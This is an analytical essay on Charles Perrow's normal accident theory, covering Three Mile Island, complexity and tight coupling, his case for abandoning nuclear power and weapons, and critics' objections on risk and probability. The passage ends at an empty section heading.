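# Whether Some Technologies Should Be Abandoned Because They Cannot Be Made Safe Enough: Perrow's Argument and Its Critics

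## What a system accident is, and why Perrow thought some cannot be prevented

Normal accident theory tries to explain why serious accidents happen in nuclear plants, chemical works, ships, aircraft and other hazardous systems. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied organisations, set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). He argued that in some systems the cause lies in how the parts fit together, so neither better equipment nor better staff can remove it. He also thought a society may therefore have to give up some technologies. Critics have disputed both claims.

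Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and came to disagree with its conclusions.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The reactor that failed was a pressurised water reactor, in which water runs in two separate loops. Water in the primary loop, under high pressure, carries heat away from the nuclear core. The steam generators transfer that heat to the secondary loop, where the water boils and the steam drives a turbine. If the secondary water stops flowing, it no longer carries heat away from the primary loop.

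Just after four in the morning, the pumps that feed the secondary loop stopped. The most likely trigger was a small leak, perhaps a cupful of water, in the equipment that purifies the feedwater, which set off a false signal. The turbine shut down and the emergency pumps started, as they should have. But a closed valve blocked each of the two emergency lines. Staff had shut both valves for a test two days earlier and probably never reopened them. A repair tag covered one of the two warning lights on the control panel, and nobody noticed the other. An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes.

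Meanwhile the pressure in the primary loop rose. A relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the loop's pressure steady. Seconds later the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The core still gave off about 6 per cent of the heat that fission had produced, because operators cannot stop fission products from decaying.

The relief valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. Water poured out through it for two hours and twenty-two minutes, and the system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of what it held. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* explains why. The valve had failed once before in the same reactor, and the plant had then added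 an indicator light for it. The light showed only that the valve had been sent an electrical command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The operators then made matters worse. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary loop. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which kept rising as steam bubbles in the core pushed water up into the tank. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely ("going solid"), because a full tank cannot absorb shocks and pipes may break. So they shut one injection pump down and throttled the other. The water fell below the top of the core, and some of the fuel melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel cladding exploded in the containment building that afternoon, but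 the building held.

### The operators' error, or the system's

The President's Commission criticized the plant's design, training and procedures, but its final report named "inappropriate actions" by the operators and their supervisors as the major cause and said they should have known they were losing coolant. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, blamed the operators more directly. It said that one valve had failed, that the plant was equipped to handle the failure, and that the operators had not followed the correct procedure.

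Perrow called this kind of verdict "retrospective" error. A judgement counts as a mistake only after somebody has worked out what was happening, and nobody in the control room had yet done so. More than a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes.

Perrow's best evidence came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same type of valve had stuck open in September 1977 and the operators had also cut back the injection pumps. That reactor was running at about 9 per cent of capacity, and its core was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The company did not send the warning until after the Three Mile Island accident, about a year and a half later, partly because some of its experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer completely with water. The Three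 Mile Island operators had therefore done what some of the manufacturer's own experts thought was right.

Davis-Besse is evidence against Perrow as well. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power utility, had also described the course of such an accident in a memo that reached the regulator in November 1977. An accident that two sets of engineers saw coming was hardly unforeseeable, and a company that passed on its warnings might have prevented it. Perrow replied that utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, that nobody had a workable way of sifting them, and that most of what goes wrong in a plant does not matter. This explains well how the warning got lost, but it does not establish his flat statement that normal accidents "cannot be prevented". The theory fits the case it was founded on only if "unanticipated" means unanticipated by the people at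 the controls when they must act.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorted accidents by how their failures relate to one another. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an order the designers expected. In a system accident, which he also called a "normal accident", several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, and for some critical period the people in charge cannot understand what they see.

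Perrow used "normal" to express "an integral characteristic of the system, not a statement of frequency". He remarked that dying is normal in the same sense, though each of us does it once. A chapter-by-chapter review of *Normal Accidents*, written for an Ohio University course, gives his rough figures for American nuclear plants. He took a tenth of the about 3,000 event reports a year to describe accidents and the rest to describe minor incidents. He thought perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents, which makes 15 to 30 a year across the industry, hardly any of which injured anyone.

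Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It arises when parts from different steps of the process sit close together, when one component serves two subsystems, or when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings, as they did with the water level at Three Mile Island.

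*Normal Accidents* illustrates the point with an oil tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi that some charts had put in the wrong place. The gash happened to lie where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated until a spark lit the gas. The crew turned water hoses on the fire and spread the oil. Later a trained fire party opened a door, met a series of explosions and withdrew, believing that the oil was still producing explosive gas. The explosions came from three "empty" gas cylinders, stored just inside the door, that had burst in the heat. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine room, but the fire could start because they were next to each other.

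Complexity in Perrow's sense has little to do with sophistication. Building fighter aircraft is intricate work, but it proceeds in a planned and visible order, which Perrow called linear. Complexity is also a matter of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, and the Ohio University review suggests that a system where 90 per cent are linear, compared with 99 per cent in others, is already among the vulnerable ones.

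Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack to stop a failure from spreading. The process can't be delayed or done another way, and any buffer or substitute must be in place beforehand because nobody will have time to improvise one. Some reactors are more tightly coupled than others. Perrow reported that the steam generators in the Babcock & Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in two rival designs.

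In that 1981 article he still used "tightly coupled" to mean "highly interactive". The book separates the two and makes them the axes of a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | The post office | Universities |

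The dam and the university show why Perrow needed both axes. When part of a dam fails, nobody can isolate it and other parts fail in turn, but the sequence is easy to understand. A university is full of unexpected interactions, and Perrow observed in a summary also titled *Normal Accidents* that it even values them. It survives them because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, or delay or retract a mistaken decision. System accidents belong to the corner of the chart where interactions are hard to understand and there is too little slack to recover from them. Perrow gave neither axis a unit of measurement, so placing a system on the chart is a matter of judgement.

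Complexity and tight coupling do not cause accidents by themselves. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies the theory to aviation, makes this point against one of his less careful sentences. The full argument also needs the premise that something is always out of order, which is easy to accept for large plants. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that among one or two thousand valves they expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times. In a complex system, some of these small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody has thought of, and if the system is also tightly coupled, the combination will spread before anyone understands it. The argument does not establish how often this will happen, and is compatible with one such accident in a decade or one in a thousand years.

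Perrow later narrowed the definition. In *Normal Accidents*, written for The Montreal Review in 2012, he limited the term to cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system still fails. He said that Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents by this definition, since both were preventable. The narrower definition makes the theory clearer, but it removes the two worst reactor accidents from the evidence for it.

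### Why better engineering would not cure the problem

Engineers naturally respond to Three Mile Island by adding protection, such as a second valve, a better gauge or an automatic shutdown. Perrow accepted that such measures help but argued that they cannot prevent every accident. According to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, he reasoned that a back-up can itself fail, or the accident can be too big for it, but the more basic problem is that designers can only guard against failures they have thought of. Operator training had the same limit, covering only the accidents that the plant's design anticipated, usually with a single main cause, because the number of possible combinations of failures is close to endless. With a thousand valves, there are 499,500 possible pairs in the wrong position and about 166 million sets of three. Nearly all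 of these would be harmless, but no simulator could run through them all to find the dangerous ones.

Safety devices also add parts, and so new ways for parts to interact. Perrow drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed growing complexity for common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several components at once. Perrow noted the irony that designers had often added the complexity to reduce such failures. A valve meant to stop water flowing backwards between two tanks may pass water forwards for years and then jam when the flow reverses. At the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, an official safety committee had insisted on an extra piece of zirconium sheet as a precaution. The coolant tore the sheet loose, it blocked the flow, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, so it doesn't prove his theory, but it does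 show that a safety device can start an accident. These examples don't establish that redundancy does more harm than good on balance, but his argument requires only that the risk never reaches zero.

His other reason is that some systems need both central control and local freedom, and Perrow held that no organisation can supply both at once. In a tightly coupled system, a departure from the prescribed sequence upsets everything downstream, so control has to be central and operators have to follow procedure. In an interactively complex system, the people on the spot meet situations that no procedure covers, so they need the freedom to investigate and use their own judgement. A dam can be run with central control and a university with local freedom, but a nuclear plant needs both. High reliability theory, a rival view based on field studies, holds that some organisations can supply both.

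Babcock & Wilcox's changes to its rule about the injection pumps show how hard the conflict is to escape. After Three Mile Island, the company told its customers to keep the pumps running. Several months later, operators at another plant followed the new instruction, which proved dangerous there, and the company moved back towards the old one. The right action depended on the kind of leak, which the operators could not know before they had to choose.

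A complex, tightly coupled system need not stay that way. Perrow thought that better organisation and technical fixes had made air traffic control both less complex and less tightly coupled. The scope for such improvement depends largely on whether the dangerous properties come from a particular design or from the process itself. Perrow thought some improvement in reactors was very likely, since the main American designs were scaled up from submarine reactors, which had to be light and responsive. But fission products decay at much the same rate in every power reactor, and the heat they produce must be removed for days after shutdown.

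### Who gets hurt

Perrow distinguished how prone a system is to system accidents from its catastrophic potential, meaning how many people such an accident would hurt. To judge that potential, he divided victims into four classes. First-party victims are the operators and other on-site workers. Second-party victims use the system or have business with it but don't control it, such as a ship's passengers. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people under the flight path of a crashing airliner. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, whom radiation or toxic chemicals can reach. He argued that the number of people generally rises steeply from one class to the next, while their compensation shrinks and the risks become harder to know.

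Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and, more arguably, genetic engineering stood out on this scale, with possible third- and fourth-party victims in the thousands or millions. Perrow put chemical plants lower, normally in the hundreds. That estimate proved too low months after the book appeared, when gas from a pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. He also counted only accidents. Ordinary pollution harms the same bystanders and future generations, and the 1985 review faulted him for giving it only a few pages. The omission matters in any comparison between nuclear power and coal, because much of coal's harm comes from plants working as intended.

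Perrow judged technologies by how prone they are to accidents, how catastrophic those accidents could be, and how much the alternatives would cost. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, restrict others, and tolerate and improve the rest. He placed nuclear power and nuclear weapons among those to abandon.

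## Perrow's case for giving some technologies up

Perrow kept his policy proposals for the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*. He wrote it as a running quarrel with economists, engineers and professional risk assessors. The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and these will sooner or later have system accidents, however well people run them.
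2. In a few of these systems, an accident could be a catastrophe for people who neither run nor use them, including people not yet born.
3. Society can get the same benefits another way, or do without them, at a cost it can afford.
4. Society should therefore abandon those few systems.

The conclusion also needs the moral premise that nobody should expose bystanders and future generations to a possible catastrophe when society can reasonably avoid it. Much of the chapter defends this premise, mostly by criticizing methods that would let everyday benefits outweigh the catastrophe.

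The first premise answers the objection that nuclear plants will be safe enough if people run them properly. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a review published in May 1984, Steven Kelman thought Perrow and the defenders of nuclear power disagreed mainly about how likely a core meltdown was, and much less about how bad it would be. The defenders could point to a good record, but Perrow answered that it was too short. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 of them came from reactors the size of the one that failed.

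Kelman, who taught public policy at Harvard, asked whether more experience or better engineering would make the surprises rarer. He said he did not know and doubted that Perrow did. In 1985 the American nuclear regulator put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island before 2005 at 50 per cent or more. No American reactor had one, which is mildly encouraging but can't refute a forecast of even odds.

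### The policy chart

Perrow used a second chart to turn the argument into policy. The horizontal axis is "net catastrophic potential". The vertical axis is the cost of alternatives, meaning what society would pay or lose by getting the same benefit another way or going without it. Curves divide the chart into three regions, which the Ohio University review of *Normal Accidents* describes as follows.

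| Policy | Position on the chart | Systems Perrow placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat lower potential and dearer alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, or expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

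"DNA research" here means splicing genes from one species into another, a technique about ten years old when Perrow wrote. He thought society was unlikely to do without the systems in the middle region, or that their benefits justified some risk, but that making them safer would take considerable effort. He considered the systems in the last region partly self-correcting and thought modest effort would improve them.

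The word "net" means that the horizontal axis combines system accidents with component failure accidents, so a technology can land in the first region even if its worst accidents are preventable. Chernobyl, for example, counts against nuclear power here, although Perrow came to regard it as preventable. The policy therefore depends less on normal accident theory than the numbered argument suggests. The theory still matters because it gives a reason to doubt any promise that better management will move a reactor to the safe side of the chart.

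To place the systems, Perrow also had to define a catastrophe. His rules, as quoted in the 1985 Columbia review of *Normal Accidents*, ignored first-party victims, the operators. For second-party victims, mostly passengers, he set the threshold at more than 100 deaths and remarked that a threshold of 200 would not have changed the analysis. For bystanders and future generations, he used rough orders of magnitude.

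Leaving out the operators has a large effect on which technologies Perrow would abandon. Mining kills miners every year, while Kelman could still write in 1984 that nuclear power had yet to kill anyone. Yet Perrow tolerated mining and wanted to abandon nuclear power. His reason was partly moral. In his 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that the risks to operators may be bearable, those to users and bystanders less so, and those to future generations least of all. Someone who thinks miners often have little real choice of work will find this ordering less convincing.

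Perrow admitted that his balancing of costs was "impressionistic". The axes of his chart have no units and the curves have no formula, so two people could accept every fact in the book and still put the same system on different sides of a line.

### Nuclear power on the chart

Perrow placed nuclear power far to the right because a large release of radioactivity could harm many bystanders and descendants. He placed it low on the vertical axis because he thought society could turn to solar power or "safe coal-fired plants", neither of which he thought had catastrophic potential. He conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause "serious" economic dislocation, but suggested that this might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area. Nuclear power therefore fell among the technologies to abandon, since it combined high catastrophic potential with affordable alternatives.

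If the alternatives cost more than Perrow thought, nuclear power moves straight up the chart, because the reactors have not changed and a meltdown is exactly as likely as before. A modest rise in that cost carries nuclear power across the first curve, where society should keep its reactors but restrict them. A larger rise carries it across the second curve, where society should tolerate and improve them. The chart thus differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because it can justify living with a possible catastrophe when the alternatives cost enough.

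The Columbia reviewer's two main complaints both concern this vertical axis. One was that Perrow's economics were "vague and superficial", with his treatment of the dislocation given as an example. The other was that he neglected ordinary pollution, which leads the chart to understate the cost of the alternatives to nuclear power. If coal replaces the reactors, its cost should include the illness and warming it causes, and energy sources differ widely in how many people they kill in ordinary use.

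Perrow eventually changed his mind about nuclear power. *A Career That's No Accident*, an IEEE Spectrum profile written when he was 81, reports that he had come to believe reactors "could be made safer than I had thought" and had become more afraid of global warming, which he called the alternative to them. Both changes weaken the case for abandoning nuclear power, the first by moving it to the left on his chart and the second by moving it up.

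The chart is less useful for nuclear weapons. A power plant can be replaced by another way of making electricity, but the alternative to a nuclear deterrent is some other way of being secure, and its cost depends on what hostile states do next. Perrow listed unilateral nuclear disarmament among the experiments he accused military and corporate risk-takers of refusing to consider, and he called it "a risky venture". He expected it to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents and help the economy. But it may also make an attack more likely, and the country's rivals would still have nuclear weapons that could be involved in accidents.

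The accident risk was real. *Normal Accidents* describes a false alarm in June 1980 at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Equipment there continually sent test messages to other command posts in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set at zero. A 46-cent computer chip failed, and the zero became a 2. NORAD had no monitors to show what it was sending out. When the alarm recurred three days later, bomber crews started their engines, but officers established in less than three minutes that it was false. They could do so because the satellites and radars, which worked independently, had detected no launch.

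This is good evidence that unplanned interactions occur, and that a check stopped one from spreading. According to Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Perrow even argued that nuclear weapon systems' tendency to fail gives some protection against a catastrophic accident, because too few of the parts are likely to work. If that is right, nuclear weapons belong further to the left on the chart than their destructive power suggests.

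### The attack on risk-benefit analysis

Most governments and companies would make these choices with some form of risk-benefit analysis. Perrow disliked nearly everything about this method, in which an analyst estimates how likely each harm is and how large it would be, puts a value on it, usually in money, and compares the total with the benefits.

Perrow's first objection to cost-benefit analysis was that it put a price on lives. He gave the examples of Ford, which had decided not to protect the fuel tank of its Pinto, and General Motors, which had rejected its engineers' warning that the Corvair would flip over without a $15 stabilizing bar. He also thought that the totals hid who gained and who lost. He cited the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who pointed out that a project designed only to redistribute wealth would appear in a cost-benefit analysis as all costs and no benefits, because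 the transfer has costs but doesn't change total wealth.

The totals also give every death the same weight, whether fifty people die on one state's roads over a holiday weekend or fifty die in a town of a hundred downwind of a reactor. But the road deaths leave about fifty communities mourning and intact, while the reactor accident destroys a town.

Risk assessors distinguished voluntary risks, such as skiing, from involuntary ones, such as leaking chemical waste. Perrow thought this distinction missed whether a company imposes a risk for profit when it could reduce it, and how much control people have over the risk. Many people have no choice about driving to work but have some control over the car, while a holidaymaker who chooses to fly has no control over the plane. He thought people could reasonably accept more risk where their own skill makes a difference, and that governments must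 step in where it doesn't.

He also accused the field of bias. He said that writers who complained that the public had lost its nerve were talking only about risks taken by large corporations and the military, and that they were not as bold about a guaranteed income or about prescribing heroin to addicts to reduce crime.

The risk estimates used in an analysis can also be badly wrong. The Ohio University reviewer illustrates this with the space shuttle, using figures that the physicist Richard Feynman reported after the *Challenger* explosion of 1986. Managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers closer to the equipment put it at 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so an analysis that used the managers' figure would have understated the risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

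Kelman, who knew the field of risk-benefit analysis, found Perrow's account of it "oversimplified if at times insightful". Analysts can correct several of the faults Perrow finds without abandoning the method. They can give extra weight to harms that fall on the poor, or to many deaths in one place, and can use a range of probabilities where nobody knows the right one. Perrow's alternative is also closer to risk-benefit analysis than his tone suggests, since he plots possible deaths on one axis and costs on the other. The Columbia reviewer remarked that "catastrophic potential" was in effect a politer name for a body count. Perrow's strongest argument is that choosing the weights is a moral and political decision, and that experts have no special authority to make it for everyone else.

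### Three kinds of rationality

That claim about authority needed support, because many experts thought the public reasoned badly about risk. Perrow replied by distinguishing three kinds of rationality. Economists and engineers use absolute rationality, calculating from probabilities and values. Psychologists study limited (or bounded) rationality, the shortcuts people take because they can't calculate everything. Social and cultural rationality, which he said "most of us live by", also includes loyalties, values and the different ways people see a problem.

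Perrow thought some experiments on limited rationality proved less than psychologists claimed. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people to guess a man's profession after telling them how many members of each profession were in a group. People used the proportions when they had no description of the man, but neglected them when given a description that carried no useful information. Perrow suggested that they made this apparent mistake because they sensibly assumed nobody would give them a description without a reason, so the laboratory setting misled them about what kind of problem it was.

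Perrow applied the same thinking to Three Mile Island. Experts had said that serious accidents would be extremely rare, and then one happened early in the life of the industry. It might have been the one accident in 300 years or the first of many, and Perrow thought it rational to suspect the latter. A calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such accidents happen once in 300 years or once in 30. The chance of at least one in the first 20 years is about 6 per cent at the lower rate and about 49 per cent at the higher rate. After an accident in that period, that person should think the higher rate nearly 90 per cent likely. The public could reach roughly the right conclusion without being good at probability.

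Perrow's case relies most on the idea of social rationality. He argued that people's different limitations are useful, since someone who counts well needs someone who understands relationships, and this need binds them together. Experts solve problems faster and better than others but are more likely to pose the wrong problem, because they recast it to suit their methods. A quantitative analyst comparing nuclear power with coal adds up the deaths per unit of electricity so far. Perrow would ask about deaths in a rare but conceivable catastrophe, the loss of whole communities, and land that stays contaminated for generations.

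Both sets of questions are legitimate, and Perrow admitted that his own framing prejudged the answer as much as the economist's did. This weakens the argument for abandonment more than he acknowledged. If neither framing takes priority, communities damaged by coal and people who would rather live near a reactor than pay more for electricity also have a claim to be heard.

### Dread and the thirty activities

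Perrow's evidence that ordinary people judge risk by sensible criteria came from a survey by Fischhoff and two other psychologists, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. All three worked at Decision Research, a private company in Oregon whose research Perrow considered the best in the field. They asked experts and members of the public to rate the overall risk of thirty activities and technologies. These were also rated on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, controllable and familiar the risk was, how well science understood it, how much people dreaded it, and whether it could kill many people at once.

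The experts and the public largely agreed on the characteristics, and therefore on which activities were dreaded or potentially catastrophic, but they disagreed about the overall risk. The experts' ratings followed the death statistics, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations. In the clearest example, members of the League of Women Voters, one of the lay groups, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty activities, while the experts ranked it twentieth. There were only fifteen experts, so their exact rankings deserve little weight, but a difference of that size is hard to dismiss as chance.

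Several of the characteristics went together, and the researchers called the most important cluster "dread risk". It combined lack of control, fatal consequences, catastrophic potential, an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and a belief that the risk was growing and hard to reduce. *Normal Accidents* treats it as the best predictor of how risky people thought an activity was. Perrow explained why he valued it by borrowing the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between "thin" and "thick" description. A thin description of a hazard is quantitative and value-free, and suits component failures. He thought system accidents were better described thickly, by including cultural values, social bonds and doubts about institutions.

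The survey shows that the public was answering a different question from the experts rather than merely failing to count, but it can't show that the public's answer was right. Dread includes a belief that catastrophe is possible and hard to prevent, and that belief can be false. People may dread a reactor because they greatly overestimate how often reactors melt down or how many people radiation has killed.

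Perrow answered that society should avoid a technology that provokes even mistaken fears, because "unreasonable fears are nevertheless real fears". This is partly right. People who live in fear of a nearby plant are worse off even if it never harms them, and their anxiety should count among the technology's harms. But it is one harm among several, and better information can often reduce it. If mistaken fear were a sufficient reason to avoid a technology, it would also count against vaccines, and anyone who wanted to stop a technology would only have to frighten people about it. Perrow himself warned in the 2001 entry that unwarranted fears are easily stimulated when risky systems multiply.

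An argument from public fear also loses force when the fear subsides. Gallup polls found that 44 per cent of American adults favoured nuclear energy in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. Some supporters may still dread it but accept the hazard because they want cheaper power or fear climate change more. Even so, anyone who cites public opposition as an argument against nuclear power should give some weight to public support.

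Perrow's 1999 afterword contains a better reply. He cited work by the sociologist William Freudenburg, who found that concern about risk and environmental damage depended less on people's politics or technical knowledge than on how far they held large organisations accountable. On this reading, people who fear a reactor are partly judging the company that runs it, and that judgement can be well informed even if they know little about radiation.

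### If a rival goes ahead

In discussing genetic engineering, Perrow addressed the objection that a country that restricts a technology may lose it to one that doesn't. American and Japanese firms were racing to bring genetic engineering to market, and investors in the United States could argue that they would win only if looser safety standards allowed faster research. According to the Columbia reviewer, Perrow answered that the public would get the same benefits whether it bought the products from American or Japanese firms. Private investors would bear most of the losses, and the lower risk of a catastrophic accident would outweigh both those losses and any indirect harm to the economy.

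The first part of Perrow's answer works well for ordinary goods, since a patient gains as much from a drug made in Osaka as from one made in Boston. He gave no estimate for the second part, so it rests on his belief that the accident risk was large and the commercial loss small. American workers and towns might also feel the loss of an industry more than he suggested.

His answer depends on two further conditions. First, the harm from an accident must stay near where it happens. If an engineered organism had escaped from a Japanese laboratory and spread around the world, American restraint would have protected nobody, and it could even have increased the danger by giving the lead to a more careless competitor. Second, the benefit must be something a country can buy from its rival. A country can't buy military power this way, so his answer doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, the other technology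 Perrow wanted to abandon. If either condition fails, a country that holds back alone may put itself at a disadvantage and still face the risk, and the case for restraint then depends on an agreement between the rivals.

### Perrow's position from 1999 to 2011

The 1999 second edition of *Normal Accidents* kept the proposal to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Its afterword put more weight on power inside organisations and on managers who put output ahead of safety. A postscript applied the theory to the "Y2K" problem, the fear that computers would fail when their two-digit years rolled over from 99 to 00. Perrow expected the date to test how tightly modern societies are coupled. The date passed without major failures, and a March 2000 review of the book in *Technology Review* left open whether preparation had prevented them or people had exaggerated the danger.

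Perrow took it as a partial correction. In the 2001 entry he credits the repairs, but observes that the many failures that still occurred stayed isolated, so the world was "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". He also weakened the second premise of his argument. Over several decades, hundreds of chemical plants had stored enough toxic material for another Bhopal, yet only one Bhopal had happened. The American government had counted 17 releases in 20 years with the same potential, but none coincided with the wrong wind, a crowded neighbourhood and a lack of warning. He concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe.

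That makes catastrophes rarer than the potential of each plant suggests, though through luck more than safety. Perrow suspected that this rarity was one reason elites kept building risky systems. His remedies had become more varied. He argued that the most dangerous systems should be abandoned, sharply scaled back, or completely redesigned to be simpler and more loosely coupled, and he even allowed that engineers might in time make nuclear plants highly reliable. His practical steps included moving plants away from cities, making companies pay for their accidents, and no longer keeping pools of spent fuel on top of reactors, where a power failure could set off a release. Ten years later, spent-fuel pools were among the main worries at Fukushima.

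*The Next Catastrophe* (2007) widened the subject to natural disasters and terrorism, and shifted the emphasis from abolishing hazards to dispersing them. According to Lewis Branscomb's review, *Risky business*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Perrow held that prevention and mitigation will always fall short, so society should "reduce the size of the targets". Operations should be smaller and further apart, and fewer people should live in vulnerable places. A smaller plant or store of chemicals limits the damage whether the cause is a stuck valve, a flood or a bomb. This approach does not depend on proving that an accident is inevitable, and it keeps most of a technology's benefits.

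Branscomb doubted that shrinking the targets through dispersal could work. Perrow blamed past disasters on executives with the wrong priorities and on governments that failed to regulate, and the same executives and governments would have to carry it out. The problem is at least as serious for abandonment, which requires more of a government than dispersal does.

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Perrow returned to the subject of nuclear power. In *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, Perrow (2011) wrote that nuclear power plants have more catastrophic potential than anything else people build except nuclear bombs. A serious accident could kill hundreds or even thousands of people and contaminate large areas for as long as a century. But he took the plants' existence as given ("Since we have them") and asked for a change in attitudes to risk.

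By November, Perrow (2011) was using stronger language, concluding in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist" because no human effort can make them safe. Much of his evidence concerned regulators. He described a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors had cleared shortly after Bhopal. Nine months later it released a toxic gas that sent about 135 people to hospital, and the inspectors then found "an accident waiting to happen". The company promised to store only as much of the Bhopal chemical as it needed, but soon resumed storing it in bulk. Perrow also claimed that a senator had threatened to halve the nuclear regulator's budget unless it carried out fewer inspections, and that the regulator complied.

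These cases show that regulation can fail badly, but not that it must. In the same article, Perrow judged that European nuclear plants, most of them in state-run industries, appeared safer than privately owned American and Japanese ones, which suggests that ownership and supervision make a difference. The phrase "too dangerous to exist" also omits his chart's condition about affordable alternatives. Fukushima was an awkward example for the claim too, because Perrow presented it in 2011 as the kind of disaster that complex, tightly coupled systems inevitably produce, but classed it as preventable a year later.

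## Whether an inevitable accident is reason enough: probability, expected loss and the worst case

Normal accident theory predicts that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident. The certainty of an accident can't by itself justify giving a system up, since people keep using cars and staircases knowing that both cause deaths every year. In his 2011 article on Fukushima, Perrow argued that because a catastrophe is always possible, society should ask whether some systems should exist at all. Answering that question requires an estimate of how often the catastrophe would happen and a rule for weighing a rare disaster against harm that happens every year.

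### How soon is "sooner or later"?

The 1985 Columbia review of *Normal Accidents* summed up Perrow's thesis as the claim that system accidents are "only a question of how soon". How soon they happen matters a great deal for policy.

Suppose every reactor has the same chance p of a severe accident in each year it operates, and that one accident does not affect the chance of another. A single reactor-year passes safely with probability 1 − p, and n reactor-years all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one accident is therefore:

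1 − (1 − p)^n

At an illustrative rate of one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years, 440 reactors running for 25 years (11,000 reactor-years) would have 1.1 accidents on average. But the chance of at least one is only about 67 per cent, because some possible histories contain two or three accidents and others contain none. Other accident rates give very different results for the same 440 reactors.

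| Accident rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 25 years | Chance of at least one in 25 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | Over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 67% | 16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 10% | 158 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 1,575 |

An accident is "inevitable" in all four rows, because the chance of one approaches 100 per cent if the reactors run for long enough. But at the highest rate the public would probably close the industry within a decade, while at the lowest rate people may well have stopped using fission centuries before the first accident.

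Even the claim that an accident is inevitable assumes that p stays above some fixed level. Suppose engineers keep improving the reactors, so that the expected number of accidents halves with each 25-year period, from 1.1 to 0.55 and so on. The risk never reaches zero, but the expected number of accidents over all future time is only 2.2, and there is about an 11 per cent chance that none ever happens. Perrow's point that designers can't foresee every combination of failures is a good reason to think p is above zero, but it does not show that p can't keep falling.

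In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. He counted two in the next three decades, at Chernobyl, only two years after his forecast, and at Fukushima. But he classed neither as a normal accident, so the success of his forecast is little evidence of how often normal accidents happen.

The industry could not have supplied a reliable value of p in 1979 either. If n reactor-years pass without a certain kind of accident, that record rules out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only rates higher than about 3/n. American plants had completed roughly 500 reactor-years without a deadly release, which ruled out only rates higher than about 1 in 170 per reactor-year. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident. Observed accident rates are more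 informative now that reactors have run for much longer.

When the evidence is this thin, the decision may depend on who bears the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known statements of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against serious threats before scientists are certain about them. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Five hundred reactor-years of experience would not have been enough for a builder to prove the reactors safe or for an opponent to prove them dangerous.

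### Expected loss and maximin

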